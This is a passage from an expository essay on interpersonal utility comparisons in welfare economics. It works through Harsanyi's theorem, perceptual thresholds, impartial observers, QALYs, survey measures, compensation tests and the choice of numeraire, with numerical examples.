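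Anyone who thinks C is better than the coin toss because C guarantees that neither person ends up with 0 must reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. In 1967 Peter Diamond challenged the assumption that society obeys the vNM conditions. In a version of his objection that d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss, a benefit can go to only one of two identical twins. If the twins have equal weights, society must be indifferent between giving it to one outright and tossing a coin for it, yet many people find the coin toss fairer.

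Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. Three planners who give Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 1, 2 or 4 will choose A, M and B respectively, the same choices that resulted from rescaling Ben's utilities, and all three satisfy every condition of the theorem. The size of each weight also depends on the scale it multiplies, and d'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the theorem does not help an ethical observer choose the scales. Harsanyi hoped to find the weights by imagining an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. Others, including Dhillon and Mertens, have added axioms that fix them.

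We have stronger grounds for using a weighted sum than for choosing any particular weights. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) lets society violate the Pareto condition slightly. When nobody prefers y to x, society may still give y a higher utility, but by at most ε. He proves that society's utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2 at every option. For example, if ε is 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, every score is within 1 point of the weighted sum. The result holds however we rescale the individual utilities, including on a 0–1 scale, but it doesn't help us choose between the three planners.

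### Do vNM utilities measure welfare?

Sen and Weymark's point that vNM differences need not measure how much a person gains is also an objection to Harsanyi. Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's welfare, but Harsanyi's theorem concerns numbers that represent their choices among lotteries. Suppose Ann's and Ben's welfare is in each case the square root of their expected vNM utility, which is consistent with all their choices. The sum of their vNM utilities is then the sum of the squares of their welfare. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner chooses A, even though total welfare is greater under M.

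The planner's choice still follows from the axioms. The objection is that his rule is not utilitarian in the ordinary sense, so the theorem does not support adding up welfare. To get that conclusion, we must also assume that the welfare a person expects from a lottery is the expected value of her vNM utility. Blackorby and colleagues assume this in their own version of the theorem, and note that the philosopher John Broome calls it the *Bernoulli hypothesis*.

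One defence starts from the economist James Mirrlees's picture of a person facing a risk, who imagines a future self for each possible outcome. If she weighs the selves' gains and losses against each other, her choices among lotteries show how large those gains and losses are. The defence is plausible if she cares about risk only because of what happens to these selves. If she also dislikes uncertainty itself, or wants to protect her worst-off self, her vNM utilities reflect this attitude as well as her welfare.

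A defender can also point out that other rules can violate the vNM conditions that Harsanyi imposed on society. Suppose that a planner adds the square roots of the utilities instead. The coin toss between A and B gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 2.5, so its score is about 3.8, but the average of the scores for A and B is only about 2.7. The planner's utility for the coin toss is therefore not its expected value, so he violates the conditions. Anyone who finds them compelling has a reason to add vNM utilities, whatever they measure, though Diamond's example of the twins may lead others to reject the conditions.

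Caradonna and Raines offer another reply, based on a common unit defined without reference to anyone's tastes. If people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, the only utilities that share such a unit are essentially vNM utilities or their normalised logarithms, which excludes the square roots. Adding the logarithms gives the Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory. But Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel, so the reply does not help someone who means felt happiness by "welfare". It also does not settle Ben's weight, since vNM utilities with different multipliers correspond to different common units.

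### Where does the comparability come from?

Sen's framework shows what follows from comparable units or levels, but someone has to supply those comparisons. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, in a 2004 handbook chapter that Caradonna and Raines quote, complain of the framework's "failure to explain how interpersonal comparisons of utility are to be interpreted". d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge a preparatory stage, in which an ethical observer chooses comparable utilities before applying any rule, and they accept that other observers may choose differently. In their example, how strongly a sum of utilities favours equal incomes depends on how quickly we assume each person's utility levels off as income rises, and they think rational people can disagree completely about this.

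Caradonna and Raines present their common unit as the missing justification for treating units of utility as comparable. They show that a planner who compares utilities only through such a unit, and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities up. Instead of assuming that Ann's and Ben's units are comparable, the planner looks for something outside both their preferences that can measure a step on each scale.

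## Can perception, empathy or shared outcomes fix the unit?

In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that two people trying to compare utilities seem to lack an "outside thing" that both could measure (quoted in Caradonna and Raines). Candidates include the smallest difference a person can notice, the judgment of someone who imagines being each person in turn, outcomes such as death that everyone can face, and the satisfaction ratings people give in surveys. Each would fix the multiplier k on Ben's scale, which Ann's and Ben's preferences leave open.

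### The smallest noticeable difference

Most people cannot taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Luce pointed out in 1956 that a drinker will therefore be indifferent between n grains and n + 1, for any n, but will care a great deal whether the cup holds no grains or several thousand. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person reliably detects, which psychologists usually take to mean in 75% of trials. In 1881 Edgeworth proposed using it as the unit of happiness. He assumed, as a first principle that nobody could prove, that one person's step equals another's.

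Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, turn the proposal into a theorem. In their model a person prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ, and cannot tell them apart when the difference in either direction is δ or less. Any other scale that fits the same choices with the same δ puts the same number of thresholds between two options, to within a fraction of one. Dividing a person's utilities by δ expresses them in noticeable steps. If Ann's threshold is 1 on her scale and Ben's is 0.25 on his, the options in steps are (10, 0) for A, (6, 12) for M and (0, 20) for B. This amounts to k = 4, and B has the largest total.

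The sum comes from a condition called Consistency, which applies when a change affects only one person. Society must prefer the change if that person does, and must be indifferent if that person cannot tell the difference. Society has its own threshold, δ₀. Suppose Ann's situation improves by exactly one of her thresholds, or one step, and nothing changes for Ben. Ann cannot tell the difference, but she would prefer any larger improvement. The same must be true of society, so its score rises by exactly δ₀. One step for Ben also adds δ₀, and we can reach any combination of whole steps by moving one person one step at a time. If Ann gains three steps and Ben loses one, the score rises by 2δ₀. Society's score is therefore a constant plus δ₀ times the total number of steps.

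The argument does not have to assume adding utilities at the start, but the condition is far from neutral. It requires society to ignore any change the affected person cannot notice, which makes one person's step worth as much as another's. If society only had to follow people's actual preferences, a planner could count Ben's steps ten times as heavily as Ann's.

Ng had derived the same sum in 1975 from a majority principle, on which society should favour a change if at least half the people notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. Argenziano and Gilboa dislike this principle because it approves of taking a cent from Ben, who doesn't notice, and giving it to Ann, who does. They compare it to hiding a cost in the fine print. Consistency does not apply to such a transfer, since it affects two people. But under the sum that follows from Consistency, society must approve of a long series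 of these transfers if Ann gains ten steps and Ben loses five. The two derivations therefore differ more in their premises than in their results.

The count also depends on which options people are given to compare. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed that each person sort the options into as many levels as they can distinguish, and that society add the level numbers. Ann and Ben can each tell A, M and B apart. If they sort only these three, the levels are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and every option totals 2. This is the Borda count, with all its faults. To find Ann's ten steps and Ben's twenty, an investigator would need many more options to fill the gaps between these three. The count depends on the 75% cutoff too. If lowering it to 60% shrinks Ann's threshold faster than Ben's, k changes.

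In its favour, the step unit agrees with some widely shared judgments. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while a healthy one may not. A starving person notices a ten-cent piece of bread, while someone who spends $500 a day probably would not notice spending $501. Counting steps would then support taxing the rich more heavily without a separate premise about how rich and poor feel. These are plausible guesses about perception, though psychologists could in principle measure what people notice.

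Luce and Raiffa objected that finer perception need not mean greater welfare. Ben may see twenty gradations where Ann sees ten because his pleasures cover a wider range, or because he notices smaller differences within the same range. Argenziano and Gilboa consider a similar problem with an exquisite bottle of wine and an ordinary one. A connoisseur notices many steps between them and a layperson hardly any, so maximising the total number of noticeable steps gives the connoisseur the better bottle, which strikes most people as unfair. They reply that it seems unfair because the layperson could learn to appreciate wine, and the connoisseur may have learned only because he was rich enough to practise. In their two-period model, drinking good wine now sharpens a person's taste later. Maximising steps over both periods gives the less sensitive person some of the good wine at the start.

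This handles tastes that people can train, but not permanently dull senses. Someone with dull senses may notice fewer differences than the connoisseur and still enjoy the better bottle as much. For that person, the rule must assume that more steps mean more welfare, which Luce and Raiffa doubted.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's impartial observer uses imagination instead of a threshold. She compares "being Ann under A" with "being Ben under M", where being Ann means having Ann's tastes as well as her circumstances. Preferences over such pairs of person and option, and over lotteries that yield them, are called *extended preferences*. Harsanyi assumed that they satisfy the vNM conditions, and that when the observer imagines being Ann, she ranks the options as Ann does. Her utility for being Ann must then be Ann's vNM utility with some unit and zero, and likewise for Ben. She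 judges society's options as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it, so she ranks them by average utility. With a fixed population, this gives the same order as the sum.

To find k, we can ask the observer to choose between A and B before she knows who she will be. As Ann she would prefer A by 10, and as Ben she would prefer B by 5k. If she is indifferent when a fair coin decides her identity, then 10 = 5k and k is 2. If she is indifferent only when her chance of being Ann is 2/3, then 2/3 × 10 = 1/3 × 5k and k is 4. The zeros cancel because her chance of being Ann is the same whichever option she picks.

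All of this assumes that the observer can make the comparison. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that people make similar comparisons whenever they think about their own past and future. Someone who says that she enjoys the piano more than she did as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes. So is someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy or take an addictive drug, since it will change what she wants. People who save for old age are guessing that their older selves will get more from the money. Pivato also considers the possibility that each of us can reliably judge only minds much like our own. He shows how to combine many such local judgments into comparisons between very different minds, provided that the judgments are consistent where they overlap.

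The argument makes complete scepticism hard to maintain, because a thorough sceptic could not explain why anyone should treat depression. But a person usually remembers being her past self, whereas Ann has no memory of being Ben. It also matters which self judges. Before therapy, a patient may prefer to stay as he is, and afterwards he may be glad of the change. Pivato says that neither preference should decide and that we must compare how well off the two selves are, which is the question the observer was meant to answer.

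Observers may also disagree. One finds the fair coin balanced, so her rate is 2 and she recommends M. Another needs a 2/3 chance of being Ann, so his rate is 4 and he recommends B. Harsanyi thought such differences would disappear with enough knowledge. He argued that people's preferences have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that all observers who took every cause of Ann's and Ben's preferences into account would arrive at the same extended preferences. The philosopher John Broome answered that a cause of a preference is not one of the things the preference is about. Two observers could know exactly why one would rather be a poet and the other a banker, and still disagree about which life is better.

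Perhaps we could combine the observers' judgments instead. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied rules that turn several people's comparisons into one, under a few mild conditions. If the comparisons carry information only about levels and differences, every such rule is dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts one observer's view. If ratios of utility are meaningful too, the rule must multiply the observers' figures together, each raised to some power. With equal powers, observers whose rates for Ben are 1, 2 and 4 would settle on 2, the cube root of 8. But ratios need a real zero as well as a unit, and vNM utility has neither. So Arrow's difficulty also arises at the earlier stage of combining comparisons, even when all the observers accept that utilities are comparable.

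Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, bases the comparison on society's own rankings of lotteries, without an imagined observer. A lottery is *neutral* if mixing it, in the same proportion, into any two others never changes which of the two society ranks higher. If society obeys the vNM conditions, every lottery is neutral. Mononen lets society violate them where people's interests conflict, as Diamond's example of the twins suggests it should. In his model, society scores an option by the lowest weighted average of people's utilities over a range of possible weights. If every transfer of utility between two people would matter to society in some situation, the neutral lotteries are exactly those that give everybody the same utility. Two neutral lotteries, one better for everyone than the other, therefore mark the same two points on Ann's scale and on Ben's, which fixes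 both the unit and the zero.

If the range shrinks to a single set of weights, society is adding utilities in Harsanyi's way, and the method cannot recover the rate. Even a small concern for the worst off avoids this, because Mononen can recover the comparison from any mixture of average and lowest utility that gives the lowest some weight. The method is also limited because it takes society's complete ranking as given and works out which comparison that ranking contains. It can show that a planner treats Ben's scale as worth 4 times its face value, but it cannot help an undecided planner judge whether 4 is right.

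### Death at 0 and full health at 1

Health economists routinely compare people by using two shared outcomes to fix the scale. They score death at 0 and a year in full health at 1 for everyone, and place other states of health between them. One method, the standard gamble, uses the lottery that defines vNM utility. Suppose Ann lives with chronic pain, and an operation could cure her or kill her. She would accept it only if the chance of a cure were at least 70%, so her present state scores 0.7. Ben has a spinal injury and would accept a similar operation if the chance were at least 40%, so his state scores 0.4. Multiplying a state's score by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs.

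A clinic can afford to treat either Ann or Ben, but not both. Treatment would restore Ann to full health for ten years, a gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 QALYs. It would raise Ben from 0.4 to 0.6 for ten years, a gain of 2 QALYs, so the clinic treats Ann.

Suppose now that Ben, when healthy, gets twice as much well-being from a year as Ann does. On a scale of well-being his gain would be 4 against her 3, and he would have priority. The QALY scale deliberately excludes such differences by treating a year of full health as equally valuable for everyone, whether rich or poor, cheerful or gloomy. As a claim about feelings, this is almost certainly false for some pairs of people. Its defenders can argue, on grounds of fairness, that a public health service should not give cheerful patients priority.

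The scale resembles range normalisation but uses named outcomes instead of each person's own best and worst. The two differ when someone thinks a condition worse than death. Suppose Ann is indifferent between dying for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of full health and an 80% chance of that condition. Its score h must then satisfy 0 = 0.2 + 0.8h, so h is −0.25, and her unit does not change. Range normalisation over all three outcomes would move the condition to 0 and death to 0.2, which would shrink the step from death to full health for her but not for people who rank death last.

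A rule that treats people equally in full health can treat them very unequally when they are ill or disabled. Suppose Ann's and Ben's conditions are untreatable, and both need emergency surgery to survive, after which each would live ten years. Saving Ann yields 7 QALYs and saving Ben yields 4, so the rule saves Ann because Ben has a disability. Many people consider this a serious injustice.

One reply is to keep the scale as a measure of health and correct for fairness afterwards. Since 2022, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to buy has multiplied health gains in severe illness by 1.2 or 1.7. A factor of 1.7 on Ben's gain at the clinic would turn 2 into 3.4 and put him ahead of Ann. It would not help in the emergency, because both face death and any severity factor would apply to both. Someone who objects to that result must give up the principle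 that a life saved counts in proportion to its quality, and then the 0–1 scale no longer determines who gets the operation.

A deeper doubt is whether the fixed points mean the same thing to everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa criticise Ng for comparing "absolute bliss" and "absolute misery" across people, because personal experience or religion may give these words different meanings. Death is better defined than misery, but a person who expects an afterlife and a person who expects nothing do not take the same risk when they accept the surgeon's 30%. Full health also varies, since a stiff hand affects a violinist and a swimmer differently. A scale for everything that matters to Ann and Ben would have to weigh health against freedom, friendship and wealth. Pivato, following Arrow, warns that choosing one set of weights for people with different aims brings back much of the problem of comparison.

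### Asking people how satisfied they are

A survey can ask Ann and Ben to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Researchers who average the answers, or add up the changes after a policy, treat a step on Ann's scale as equal to a step on Ben's. They thus take from the survey both the utilities and an exchange rate of 1 between them.

Whether this makes sense depends partly on the wording of the question. One widely used version asks people to picture a ladder whose top is the best possible life for them and whose bottom is the worst. Someone who takes this literally applies range normalisation to her own life, so a person with narrow prospects and a person with wide ones can both report a 10. If people think instead of the best and worst lives anyone could have, their answers come closer to a common unit. People also use the scale differently. A cautious respondent who keeps every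 answer between 3 and 7 will report a gain of 2 where someone who uses the whole scale reports 5.

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues tested for such habits in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). Alongside the usual questions about well-being, they asked roughly 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people look at the same thing and one consistently rates it higher, the gap reflects how they use numbers. The researchers found that scale use varied substantially and was correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results about well-being but not others.

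The correlation weakens the usual defence of survey averages, that individual quirks cancel out in a large sample. They cancel only if they are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. If older people use the scale differently from younger people, a larger sample will give a more precise but still biased estimate of the difference between them. Calibration helps with this problem, but it does not resolve Jevons's doubt, because two people who both rate their satisfaction 7 are no longer rating something they can both observe.

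In *Happiness Surveys*, Ng tries to build the unit into the questionnaire by having respondents report their happiness in just-perceivable increments of pleasure and pain, so that the answers count steps instead of positions on a ladder. Respondents also compared his questionnaire with the traditional kind, and he concludes from their judgments that his is better. Their approval is some evidence that the questions make sense to people, but they were judging their own answers and could not check them against anyone else's. The problem of the connoisseur also applies to Ng's numbers.

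Even if survey answers were perfectly comparable, they might be the wrong thing to add, because people get used to hardship and compare themselves with those around them. Pivato notes that one might reasonably judge a contented slave to be worse off than a self-pitying millionaire with expensive tastes, although the slave feels happier. Someone who cares only about feelings will accept the slave's answer, but anyone else needs a standard of well-being that the survey did not ask about.

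### When the rate is only roughly known

All four standards have serious problems if we expect an exact rate from them, but often we don't need one. In 1970 Sen observed that some comparisons are obvious even if precise ones are impossible, and asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. He proposed using a range of welfare weights instead of a single set, and ranking one option above another only if its weighted sum is larger for every set of weights in the range.

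Suppose we are confident only that k lies between 1.5 and 2.5. M has the largest total throughout this range, so it ranks first. A has a higher total than B when k is below 2 and a lower one when k is above 2, so the two are unranked, which doesn't mean they are equally good. If the range widens to 1 to 2.5, M still has a higher total than B for every value of k, but no longer has a higher total than A for every value. With an unlimited range, none of the three ranks above another, which is the same result as requiring Ann and Ben to agree unanimously.

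Pivato offers a theory of where such ranges could come from. He describes each person by a physical state, such as health and wealth, and a psychological state that includes beliefs and desires, and he ranks combinations of the two without requiring that every pair be comparable. For example, if Zara and her family and friends are safe and healthy, while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara's state ranks higher on almost any account of well-being. If their circumstances were similar, the ranking could leave their states uncompared. The earlier *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) showed that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the Pareto frontier to a fairly small part. Pivato thinks crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to fund disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to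 protect millions from a deadly plague.

The method depends on someone setting good limits for k. If we admit every standard with a plausible defence, the range grows with each one. A balanced coin put k at 2 for the impartial observer, and the perceptual thresholds put it at 4. Admitting both rates and everything between them rules out A, because M has a higher total at every rate in that range. It leaves M and B unranked, because which of them has the higher total changes at k = 3. To choose between them, we would have to reject one of the two standards or find a reason to trust one more.

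## Can money or another common good serve as the unit?

Economists who advise governments usually measure a person's gain by the most he would pay for it, then add up these amounts across people. They rarely ask anyone to imagine being someone else. If a person would have paid $30 for a ticket that cost him $20, he gains $10, which economists call his consumer surplus. Money is an obvious candidate for the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa wanted, since everyone uses it and a dollar is the same dollar whoever holds it.

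Adding surpluses amounts to adding utilities if each person's utility is α times his money plus some function of another good, where α can differ between people. Dividing each person's utility by his α gives scales on which an extra dollar adds 1 for everybody, and Peitler and Schlag note that the sum on these scales is total consumer surplus. If the total is higher under one arrangement than under another, some set of payments would make everyone prefer the first. But they add that if nobody makes the payments, using the total to choose still trades one person's well-being against another's. The trade comes from dividing by α. If α measures how much good a dollar does someone, the division removes the difference between a person who badly needs money and a person who doesn't.

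### Could the winners pay the losers?

Kaldor and Hicks hoped that hypothetical payments would make interpersonal comparisons unnecessary. Under Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Under Hicks's test, it is an improvement if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, calls a change that passes a "potential Pareto improvement" and explains that the hypothetical payments cost nothing to administer and do not affect how much anyone works.

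If the winners actually compensate the losers, everyone gains and no comparison between people is needed. If they don't, a change worth $1,000 to Ann that costs Ben $900 leaves Ben $900 worse off. Calling this an improvement means counting Ann's dollars and Ben's dollars as equal, which is the comparison the test was supposed to avoid.

A change and its reversal can also both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, give a simple case in which two people with the same tastes swap circumstances. Suppose, for example, that Ann has $20,000 a year and 50 years to live, Ben has $100,000 a year and 40 years to live, and both rank lives by income multiplied by years. After a swap, Ann could pay up to $75,000 a year without being worse off than before, because 25 × 40 = 20 × 50. Ben would need $60,000 a year, because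 80 × 50 = 100 × 40. Ann can compensate Ben with $15,000 to spare, so the swap passes. Swapping back is the same change with the names exchanged, so it passes too.

The incomes cancel out, since one person gains $80,000 and the other loses it. The $15,000 comes from the ten years of life that pass from the winner to the loser. The winner values them at $5,000 a year, judging by her old standard of living, and the loser values them at $20,000, judging by his. Each swap therefore seems to move the years to the person who values them more.

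Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and the reverse change fails. This rules out both swaps. But Fleurbaey and Hammitt construct a case with three situations in which moving from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first all pass the stricter test. The years are valued from a different starting point at each step, so the sums of money for two steps need not add up to the sum for making both changes at once. They show that this can happen with any good as the measure, and with welfare weights that stay fixed when people's circumstances change.

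Another problem, named after the economist Robin Boadway, who described it in 1974, is that the amounts people would pay can have a positive total even when the winners could not compensate the losers. Suppose there are 100 apples and 100 loaves of bread, and a loaf always costs $1. Ann spends three quarters of her income on apples and Ben spends three quarters of his on bread. At first each has $100 and an apple costs $1, so Ann has 75 apples and 25 loaves, and Ben has the reverse. Nobody can rearrange these goods to make both of them better off. Now suppose a redistribution gives Ann most of the spending power. Apples rise to $2, and Ann ends up with goods worth $250 and Ben with goods worth $50. At the new prices, Ann could give up about $82 and be as well off as she was at first, while Ben would need about $69. The total is a $13 gain, although there are as many apples and loaves as before.

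The $13 exists only while an apple costs $2. If Ann began to pay, Ben would spend most of the money on bread, and apples would get cheaper. Once he was as well off as at first, she would be only as well off as at first too, with nothing left over. Fleurbaey and Hammitt note that a proper Kaldor test must allow for such price changes, whereas an analyst who adds up what people would pay does not. The same thing happens in any economy with fixed quantities of goods. At the new prices, everyone's old goods cost as much in total as everyone's new goods. But people can usually reach their old standard of living more cheaply by buying less of whatever has become more expensive, so the sum of what they would pay is positive. It is also positive, at about $9, for the move back to equal incomes.

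Some economists defend the unweighted total even if nobody pays compensation. One argument is that over many decisions everyone wins some and loses some, and ends up ahead. Hammitt points out that whether people end up ahead depends on the rule used for comparison, and that adding dollars tends to give more weight to wealthier people, who can pay more. The argument is therefore weakest where the same people keep losing. Another argument is that governments should choose the policies with the largest total and correct the distribution through taxes, which do it more cheaply. This is a good reason not to distort every road and hospital for the sake of redistribution. But taxes cannot easily correct for a policy that affects people with the same income differently. Hammitt adds that the argument assumes there is a single total to maximise, but the total depends on the good used to measure it.

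### Measuring the same gains in another good

Suppose there are two goods, m and g. Ann would give 3 units of m for a unit of g, and Ben would give 2 units of g for a unit of m. One option gives Ann a unit of g, and the other gives Ben 2 units of m. Measured in m, Ann gains 3 and Ben gains 2, so Ann should get the unit of g. Measured in g, Ann gains 1 and Ben gains 4, so Ben should get the 2 units of m.

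Both measurements are correct. Choosing m as the numeraire scales Ann's and Ben's utilities so that a unit of m is worth the same to both, and choosing g does this for a unit of g. The switch doubles Ben's scale and divides Ann's by 3, so Ben counts for six times as much relative to Ann as before. Peitler and Schlag use the example to show that total consumer surplus depends on which good serves as money.

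If Ann and Ben could trade, the disagreement would disappear. They would trade until both put the same relative value on the two goods at the margin, and then it would not matter which good measured a small change. The problem is serious for things that people cannot buy and sell freely, such as health and clean air. Hammitt compares two policies that each cost every person the same amount. Policy A extends lives in a poorer group, and policy B extends lives in a richer group by less. Suppose each group has one person, the cost is $75,000 each, and the poorer person would pay $50,000 for an extra year of life and the richer person $200,000.

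| Policy | Years gained | Net total in dollars | Net total in life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, by the poorer person | −50,000 | +0.125 |
| B | 1, by the richer person | +50,000 | −0.875 |

Only B is worth doing if we measure in dollars, but if we measure in life-years only A is, because losing $75,000 is equivalent to losing a year and a half of life for the poorer person and about four and a half months for the richer person.

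Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, explains that the less a person values the numeraire, the more units of it he needs to express a given gain, and the more his interests count in the total. Using money as the numeraire therefore favours the people who value money least. Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replies that a proper analysis gives the same result in any numeraire. He is right if the analyst first multiplies each person's gain by the social value of a unit of the numeraire to that person. But Johansson concedes that nobody can observe these values, so his analysis needs the exchange rates between people that the numeraire was meant to supply.

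Nyborg and Medin took the data from seven surveys that had asked people what they would pay for public goods. The usual total assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. When they assumed instead that the public good was worth the same to everyone, the estimated total benefits changed greatly. This doesn't show that money is the wrong unit. Brekke had argued in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (1993) that money and units of environmental quality are equally natural choices. Using money favours people who would pay a lot for the environment, but he thought it wrong to call this a bias, since there is no correct choice to measure it against.

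Health is not a neutral replacement either. If life-years are the numeraire, an extra year counts the same whoever gets it. Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out that the total is then the same whether two people each live to 50 or one dies at 20 and the other at 80. Whatever good serves as the unit, an unweighted total does not depend on how people share it.

### What income would do as well at fixed prices?

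The reversals and cycles arise because the starting point changes with each comparison. Money-metric utility avoids this by fixing one set of reference prices in advance. A person's score for a bundle of goods is the smallest income that would let him live equally well at those prices. The score represents his preferences, since he needs a higher income to match a better bundle. Because the reference prices never change, a ranking by total scores cannot cycle.

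Someone still has to choose the reference prices, and the choice can change which distribution is better. In the example of apples and loaves, if the reference price of an apple is $1, Ann and Ben both score 100 under equal incomes, for a total of 200. After the redistribution to Ann they score about 149 and 42, for a total of 191, so equal incomes are better. If the reference price is $2, equal incomes give about 168 and 119, for a total of 287, while the redistribution gives 250 and 50, for a total of 300, so the redistribution is better. The higher price gives Ann's gains more weight relative to Ben's losses, because she mostly eats apples and her standard of living becomes more expensive to match.

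Paul Samuelson, who named the measure in 1974, warned against adding different people's scores. Caradonna and Raines quote him calling the practice a "perversion" and advising that "any such temptation should be resisted". The scores are useful for tracking one person over time, but their construction does not imply that a reference dollar does as much for Ben as for Ann.

### A dollar at the poverty line

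Totals in money usually treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone at every income, so they can't count it as doing more for the poor. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone only at the poverty line. They divide each person's vNM utility of consumption by how fast it rises at that line. A little more consumption there then adds the same amount to everyone's rescaled utility. Away from the line, the value of a dollar depends on each person's attitude to risk.

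They derive this scale from a principle about transfers. Suppose society obeys the vNM conditions and respects unanimous preferences, so that Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose also that moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, provided neither crosses the line and nobody faces any risk. If Ann is just below the line and Ben just above it, moving a dollar from Ben to Ann must not lower the sum, so a dollar must be worth at least as much for Ann as for Ben. The reverse holds if they change places, so a dollar at the line must be worth the same for both, which fixes their weights.

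Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that we cannot go further and approve of every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one if people's attitudes to risk differ. If we did, the same argument would apply at every income, so a dollar would have to be worth the same to Ann and Ben whenever their incomes were equal. Their utilities would then rise at the same rate at every income, so they would have the same attitude to risk.

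For example, suppose that the line is $10,000, that Ann's vNM utility is the logarithm of her consumption, and that Ben's is the square root of his, so Ann is more risk-averse. If a dollar at the line is worth 1 for both, then a dollar at $5,000 is worth 2 for Ann and 1.41 for Ben, and a dollar at $40,000 is worth 0.25 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. At equal consumption, the more risk-averse person therefore has priority below the line, and the less risk-averse person has priority above it. If no one likes risk, a dollar is always worth at least as much to anyone below the line as to anyone above it. The best division therefore puts nobody above the line when there is too little to bring everybody up to it, and leaves nobody below the line when there is enough.

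The unit is exogenous because the value of a dollar at the poverty line doesn't depend on what Ann and Ben want. But someone has to choose the line, and raising it from $10,000 to $40,000 would halve Ben's weight relative to Ann's. The principle about transfers also treats two people with the same income as equally needy. If Ben has a disability that makes ordinary life more expensive, someone must adjust his income before applying the rule. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow for this by letting "consumption" mean a broader measure of well-being that is already comparable between people, but then part of the interpersonal comparison is built into that measure.

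A second theorem also fixes the zero, which allows comparisons between populations with different members. It assumes that some level of consumption is neutral, meaning that if everyone is at that level, adding another person at it makes things neither better nor worse. It also assumes that a population facing a shared risk is no worse off if someone less risk-averse replaces one of its members. With the Pareto principle, these conditions make everyone's utility equal to 0 and equally steep at the neutral level, which takes the place of the poverty line. This theorem does not need the assumption that nobody likes risk.

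The condition about risk aversion is plausible when people face risk, but the scale also ranks people who face none. If Ann and Ben both receive $40,000 for certain, Ann scores about 13.9 and Ben 20, in thousands of dollars at the line. It is hard to see why Ann should count as worse off because of how she would feel about a gamble she does not face. The first theorem does not have this consequence because it does not involve levels.

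### Any change that everyone values equally

Dollars, life-years and dollars at the poverty line all come from goods that people consume. Caradonna and Raines ask what a good must be like to serve as a unit, and find that it does not have to be a good at all. A *virtual commodity* is a family of transfers, written φ_t, that turn any option x into another option, "x with t more units". Adding nothing must leave x unchanged, so φ_0(x) = x. Adding t units and then s more must give the same result as adding t + s at once. A utility u has this commodity as its unit if

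u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t

for every option x and every t that can be added. Several people's utilities are comparable, in Caradonna and Raines's sense, if one virtual commodity satisfies the equation for all of them.

For a consumer, φ_t might add t loaves to his bundle, or multiply everything in it by a factor whose logarithm is t. For lotteries, it might move probability from bad prizes to good ones while keeping the proportions within each group the same. The definition of a transfer doesn't refer to anyone's tastes, but the transfer works as a unit for a person only if he always prefers more of it and adding the same amount to two options never changes which one he prefers.

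Every virtual commodity that qualifies under a person's preferences determines one utility scale, up to an added constant, and every scale has at least one virtual commodity as its unit. If Ann and Ben have the same preferences, any common unit therefore gives them the same scale, apart from the zero. On this theory, Jevons's thousandfold difference between two people who choose alike cannot affect the total, because the definition excludes it. This is a reasonable convention for a planner who knows only people's preferences, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the difference might be real.

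A set of utility scales has a common unit only if, at every option, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Each utility has a *gradient* at each option, the list of rates at which it rises as each good increases. The required change exists unless we can multiply the gradients by numbers that sum to 1 and add the results to get zero. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under a mild regularity condition, the scales are comparable if and only if the gradients cannot be combined to give zero in this way at any option.

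Caradonna and Raines apply the test to money-metric utilities. Three households buy two goods and differ in how much they like each. With reference prices of 2 and 1, the gradients of their money metrics, when a household has one unit of each good, are (2/3, 4/3), (4/3, 4/3) and (2, 1). Multiplying these by 6, −9 and 4 gives (4, 8), (−12, −12) and (8, 4), which add up to (0, 0). If a small change in the goods raised all three scores by the same amount, this combination of scores would rise by 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 times that amount. But its gradient is zero, so it cannot rise, and no such change exists. The three scores therefore share no unit in this sense, even though all are in dollars at the same prices, and this result gives Samuelson's warning a mathematical basis. Their logarithms do share a unit, because increasing both goods by 1% raises each logarithm equally. Caradonna and Raines also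 use these households to show that the two sums can disagree about a tax reform.

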